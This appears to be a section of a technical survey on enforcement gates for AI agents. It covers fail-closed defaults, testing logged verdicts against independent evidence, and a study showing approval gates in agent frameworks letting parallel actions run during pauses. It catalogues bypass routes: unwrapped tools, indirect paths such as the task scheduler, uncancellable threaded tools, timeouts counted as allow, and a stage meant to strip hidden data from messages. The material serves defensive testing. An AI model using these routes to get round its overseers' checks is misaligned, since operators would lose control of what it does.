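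A developer might reasonably write a check that raises an exception when it finds a password in a message. The system would ignore the exception and send the message. If the check wrote "blocked" to the log just before raising the exception, the log would record a block that never happened.

In Metere's monitor, a check blocks a message by returning an explicit "cancel", which no later check can reverse. If a check in enforcing mode crashes, the code that runs the checks catches the exception and turns it into a "cancel". A crash that did not block messages in audit mode will therefore block them once an operator moves the rule to enforcement.

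Even this monitor does not fail closed everywhere. One of its stages uses a language model to rephrase the message, which destroys data hidden in the choice of words. If the model is unavailable, the message skips that stage. This may be a sensible compromise because the other stages still run, but a model outage would remove the monitor's broadest defence against hidden data. Logging each skipped stage would at least show which messages were sent without rephrasing. The default is stricter for images and sound. Files with a valid signature from a trusted source can skip the filters, but no file qualifies until the operator sets up trusted signatures.

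Kaptein and colleagues hold that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantees, and that a production system then needs spare capacity, health monitoring and timeouts that block the action. Timeouts need as much care as crashes, because if a check that takes longer than two seconds counts as "allow", anyone who can slow the policy engine can bypass it.

### The cost of stopping everything

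The outage of 19 July 2024 showed how much damage a fault in a widely used security sensor can do. CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to the detection rules of its Falcon sensor (no relation to Falco), which runs partly inside the Windows kernel. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and needed manual repair.

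CrowdStrike's root cause analysis traced the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, while the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value and the tests passed. The update contained the first rule to examine that field. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and the faulty read crashed the whole machine because it happened in the kernel.

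The crash caused by CrowdStrike's update was unplanned and stopped all work on the affected machines, including work unrelated to security, whereas a policy that fails closed refuses only the actions it covers. An operator who puts an agent's sensor in the kernel exposes every other program on the machine to some of this risk. Linux reduces the risk by verifying eBPF programs before they run, but that check cannot detect a valid rule that blocks the wrong action. CrowdStrike's update contained only data for an installed sensor, so operators should test new rules as carefully as new code and release them to a few machines first.

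Microsoft responded in part by working with security companies on running their products outside the Windows kernel. In June 2025 it announced a private preview of the interfaces for this. A fault in such a product should then crash only one process, which Windows can restart, instead of the whole machine. The operator has to decide whether the agent keeps working during the restart. If it does, it runs for a short period without the sensor, which is much easier to miss than an outage of the whole machine.

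MITRE's framework could produce a different kind of mass outage. Its check of the loaded software either passes or fails, and a failure revokes the machine's trust. If a vendor published a wrong reference value for the kernel, every healthy machine that used it could fail its next check and lose its keys. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it, but the replacement would fail the same check. They also call for people to supervise automated recovery in large fleets. A limit on how many machines can lose their keys at once would be a sensible addition.

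An operator can make different choices for different actions. If the policy engine is unavailable for ten minutes, a coding agent could go on reading project files and editing a disposable copy of the code, while the gateway holds irreversible actions, such as payments, e-mails and connections to new addresses, until the engine can evaluate them. The agent would then lose little work. The gateway needs its own copy of this fallback rule because it can't get one from the engine during the outage.

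## Testing whether reported and actual enforcement agree

An operator can check a gate's log by attempting actions whose correct outcome is known, then looking where each action would take effect to see whether it did. If the log lists an upload as blocked but the file is on the server, the log is wrong. The same test can reveal actions that never reached the gate, as long as the evidence comes from somewhere the gate does not control.

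### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Write down what would count as a violation.
2. Put an independent log at the commit point.
3. Attempt permitted and prohibited actions by direct and indirect paths.
4. Compare the gate's verdicts with the effects in the independent log.

The violation condition should have a yes-or-no answer. For the `.env` rule, it could be "the outside server receives any of the file's contents". For an approval rule, it could be "the mail server accepts the message before the person has decided". Writing the condition before the test keeps the tester from excusing a bad result afterwards, for instance by deciding that an early e-mail was "already in progress". To test the approval condition without comparing clocks on two machines, the tester can leave the request undecided, read the mail server's log and only then click "reject". If the message was already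 in the log, the rule was violated.

The independent log can be a test mail server, a web server that stores what it receives, or a database's own records. Neither the agent nor the gate should be able to write to it directly. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness with a hash-chained record of which gate decided each step. The code relied on each gate to identify itself, so a gate could give a false name and the chain would still be valid.

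The agent's own account is no better as evidence. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on workspace agents, counts an attack as successful only when evidence from process events, network events and the final state of the machine confirms the effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) scored 1,440 runs from the records of the services that owned the data, without reading any text from the model. For permitted actions, the check should also cover the content. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) wrote 4,800 objects to Microsoft's Azure cloud through a gate, then retrieved them separately and confirmed that the bytes matched what the gate had approved.

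Each prohibited action needs a permitted counterpart, such as uploading a public README to the same server. Otherwise, a broken gate that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses such pairs and counts a block only if the expected guard intervened and the forbidden effect is absent, so an upload that failed because the server was offline would not count as enforcement. The tester can also run each prohibited action once with the gate switched off, using a fake secret, to confirm that the action would have worked.

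An operator's test should include forbidden actions hidden in scripts and supporting files, as ActPlane's trace benchmark did. *Metis* (2026) points out that tools with equivalent effects may pass through different checks, so a gate has to report which paths it covers. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways around the gate to try for each kind of effect, such as calling the file system directly, using a different network client and replaying an approved patch on another version of the code. Some cases should also change the relevant facts between the check and the action, as *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) did in 36 of its 216 test episodes.

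The tester also has to confirm that the test can fail. In *Bounded Loops*, a test of a program launcher passed because the stand-in for the platform always gave the answer needed to pass. Khan deliberately put five faults into a gate's code, and the test suites caught all five. More simply, an operator can disable a rule and check that the test then reports violations.

The tester needs to match each verdict with the effect of the same attempt, for example by putting a different number in each uploaded file. Without this, a denied upload followed by a successful retry would look like a single block that failed. The tester should also decide beforehand how long to wait for late effects. Some outcomes will remain unclear, for instance if the independent log lost its connection. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) records these as uncertain, separately from effects that differ from what was approved.

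*LEANGUARD* (2026) compared reported and actual enforcement for a guard that checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, the guard stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. Without the guard, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed data.

### Four conditions for a stop

Khan tested whether agents really stop when a person or a time limit tells them to. Agent frameworks usually offer an approval gate, a way to cancel a run and some form of timeout. Khan wrote down four conditions that an operator would expect these controls to meet:

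- While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Each action takes effect at most once, even if the framework repeats a step after a pause.
- Once the caller has learned of a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The frameworks do not formally promise to meet these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, their documentation and practical guides, and leaves it to the maintainers to say whether a failure is a bug or a design choice.

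Khan tested controls in six frameworks. For each control, Khan wrote a small program with no language model and defined what would count as a violation before running it. The program's tool added a line to a log exactly at the commit point.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Earlier action runs again after the pause | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
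|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate before the action | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | No, but the error arrives only after the action has landed |

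All five implementations with an approval gate before execution let a parallel action complete during the pause. LangGraph, for example, runs a workflow in steps, and all the branches that are ready run in the same step. An approval request suspends only its own branch, and the framework returns control to the caller once the step is over. By then, the parallel action has already happened, so nobody can reject it. In one demonstration, a web request reached its server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

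Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate and up to three actions. All 577 actions that were in the same step as the gate but on another branch ran during the pause. Khan also checked 331 actions on other branches in later steps and 363 that came after the gate on its own branch, and none of them ran during the pause. A developer using LangGraph can therefore keep an action from running during the pause by placing it after the gate on the same branch.

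Whether cancelling a tool stopped it depended on how its code ran, which an operator would rarely notice. In three Python frameworks, Khan tested the same tool as asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the framework, and on a separate worker thread. Cancelling stopped the asynchronous version, but the threaded version kept running and completed its action. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version kept running and completed its action.

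Moving to a more durable workflow engine fixes only some of these problems. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records completed steps so that it can resume after a crash. Temporal did not repeat an earlier action, but it still ran a parallel action while waiting for approval. Nothing in its documentation implies that it would hold parallel actions during that wait.

### How often agents trigger the failure

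A parallel action can run during a pause only if the agent requests several actions at once. Khan connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had produced this pattern in earlier trials. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the parallel action ran while approval was pending.

| Model | Runs with a leak, of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

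Whenever a model requested the risky action alongside a harmless one, the risky action leaked. This follows almost directly from the test's design, which put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another. How often each model requested the two actions together was less predictable.

Models did this far less on tasks that Khan had not written. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work for shops and airlines, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of calls that included a change also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did.

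The task seems to matter as much as the model. When Khan asked GPT-4o for two independent changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are not unusual, at least in benchmarks. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two changes.

There is less evidence from real deployments. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly repeated actions and mixed-up approval requests. None described an action that ran while a person was still deciding. Operators might never notice such actions, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they are rare.

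### SoundGate

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that the agent's tools must query before they act. A 22-line Python wrapper sends the gate the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The tool acts only if the gate returns "release".

The gate applies its checks in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an action with the same run and key, it refuses the duplicate.
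3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Suppose an agent requests a refund under the key `refund:order-1182`, and LangGraph repeats the step after a pause. The second request uses the same key, so the gate blocks it. If a developer generated a new key for every attempt, the customer could get two refunds.

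The order of checks can also leave a customer without a refund. If the tool crashes after the gate's release but before sending the refund, a retry looks like a duplicate. This still satisfies Khan's condition, which sets only a maximum of one, but a log of releases would show a refund that never happened.

When Khan routed the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none leaked. This result depends on every action passing through the gate, so a developer who forgets to wrap one tool leaves a way around it.

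Khan built two ways to close that gap for network traffic. One puts the tools and the gate in an isolated network on the machine, where connections to outside addresses fail. The other attaches eBPF programs to the tool's group of processes, and the kernel refuses traffic to any address except the gate's. In both cases, a forgotten wrapper causes an error instead of an unnoticed leak. The published tests used harmless local actions, so a real deployment also seems to need a service at the permitted address that forwards released requests to the outside.

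Neither network route covers files, shared memory or local communication between processes. In a small test, a separate filter on system calls blocked all three. Landlock, another Linux feature, can limit writes to chosen folders.

In 20 τ-bench episodes, the gate added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, while a typical episode took about 37 seconds. Saving each decision to disk before answering, so that it survives a crash, raises the median to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The gate released all 20 legitimate changes in the test, but each received immediate approval, and 20 is too few to rule out a fairly high rate of wrongful refusals.

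Khan used three verification tools to check that a mathematical model of the gate's decision logic meets the four conditions, including when requests arrive at the same time and for any number of runs and keys. Khan relied on testing to check whether the actual program matches the model. The two always agreed across 12 million random operations, and another tool searched the possible orderings of two competing threads in the program. This work exposed two bugs, one of which could release the same action twice. The proofs do not cover the wrappers, the network connection, the operating system or the person who approves the actions.

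### From counts to rates

An invented example shows how far a gate's own figures can be from the real ones. A tester makes 100 prohibited attempts to upload a fake secret, and all of them succeed when the gate is off. With the gate on, 90 attempts reach it and it denies them all, but 4 of those still succeed, perhaps because the upload was already running on a worker thread. The other 10 never reach the gate and all succeed.

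| Outcome | Direct path | Indirect path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied, with no effect | 58 | 28 | 86 |
| Denied, but took effect | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Never reached the gate, and took effect | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All prohibited attempts | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The gate reports blocking 100% of prohibited attempts because it denied all 90 that it received. The independent log contains 14 uploads, so the gate actually prevented 86%.

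Measuring wrongful refusals requires permitted attempts. Suppose the tester also makes 200 permitted uploads, and 180 reach the gate. The gate wrongly stops 9 of them, and the rest succeed.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Prohibited attempts that reach the gate ÷ all prohibited attempts | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Prevention rate | Prohibited attempts that the gate keeps from taking effect ÷ all prohibited attempts | 86 ÷ 100 = 86% |
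| False-block rate | Permitted attempts that the gate stops ÷ all permitted attempts | 9 ÷ 200 = 4.5% |

Missing hooks account for the drop from 100% to 90%, and denials that did not stop the action account for the further drop to 86%. The operator would have to fix these problems separately, because adding hooks would not stop an upload that continues after a denial.

Better coverage can also raise the false-block rate. If all 200 permitted uploads reached the gate and it wrongly stopped the same share of the uploads it checked as before, it would stop 10 instead of 9. An operator who compared only the false-block rates might conclude that the gate had got worse.

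The prevention rate depends on the mix of attempts, because the gate in the example prevents 97% of direct attempts but only 70% of indirect ones. If nine in ten prohibited attempts in real work were direct, the gate would prevent about 94% overall. But if all 10 bypasses used the machine's task scheduler, an attacker who knew this could succeed every time. It is therefore better to report a separate rate for each path.

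Testers should also report unclear outcomes. If the independent log had been down during 5 of the 86 apparently successful blocks, the tester could say only that the prevention rate was between 81% and 86%.

The false-block rate leaves out some of the effect on the agent's work, so *LEANGUARD* also reports task success. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with a guard that gave feedback on its refusals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the guard refused without feedback, they completed 68.9%. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) used a scripted planner so that enforcement was the only difference between runs. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning, and it could also make the agent less useful in runs that would never have broken the policy.

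### Untested paths

Even on the paths tested, a guard with no observed failures may still fail. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, ordinary database writes were unsafe in 20.8% of 216 episodes, but none were unsafe with a guard that checked the full condition in the same step as the write. The 95% upper bound on the guard's failure rate was 1.4%, which could still be too high for large payments.

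That bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If nobody tried the task scheduler, a thousand successful blocks elsewhere would be no evidence that actions through it are blocked. Repeating attempts on one path reduces uncertainty only about that path, so testing new paths can find gaps that repetition would miss.

Tests on hand-picked cases also reveal little about how a policy performs in ordinary work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tried a policy on 22 constructed actions. The policy blocked all 6 prohibited actions and none of the 14 legitimate ones, but it missed both cases that the researchers had chosen as blind spots. The researchers do not treat zero out of 14 as an estimate of the general false-block rate. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

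A system can pass a test of one condition but fail to meet a related one. The desktop harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* passed its builder's test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the broader checklist item on stopping. It met 11 of the checklist's 30 items and failed 14, and the other 5 were not tested.

### When to repeat the test

Results apply to the versions and settings in the test. An operator should repeat it after any of these changes:

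- a new version of the framework, the gate or the operating system
- a new tool, or a change in how an existing tool runs
- a new rule, or a switch from audit mode to enforcement
- a new model, or a setting that allows more parallel calls
- an incident that reveals a path missing from the test

A change to a tool is easy to overlook. A developer who moves a tool to a worker thread for speed could make it impossible to cancel, even though the policy and the gate stay the same. A new model is less likely to affect how the gate handles a given action, but it can change how often agents use a weak path, as the differences between GPT-4o and Claude suggest.

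Scripted tests are quick enough to run automatically after each change. Tests with live agents take longer, partly because an old log doesn't show what the agent would do after a new refusal. *agent-risk* (2026) reduces the work by saving a copy of the agent's sandbox before each step that a monitor flags as risky. To assess a new gate, the operator restarts the agent from the saved points where that gate would have refused, so only the rest of each run needs repeating.

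In a trial with 7,200 recorded episodes and two gates, this method estimated the probability of harm to within 1.5 percentage points of live tests. Once the log existed, the method used 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live. It works only if an agent restored from a saved point behaves like one that has run without interruption, so the operator should check some estimates against live runs.
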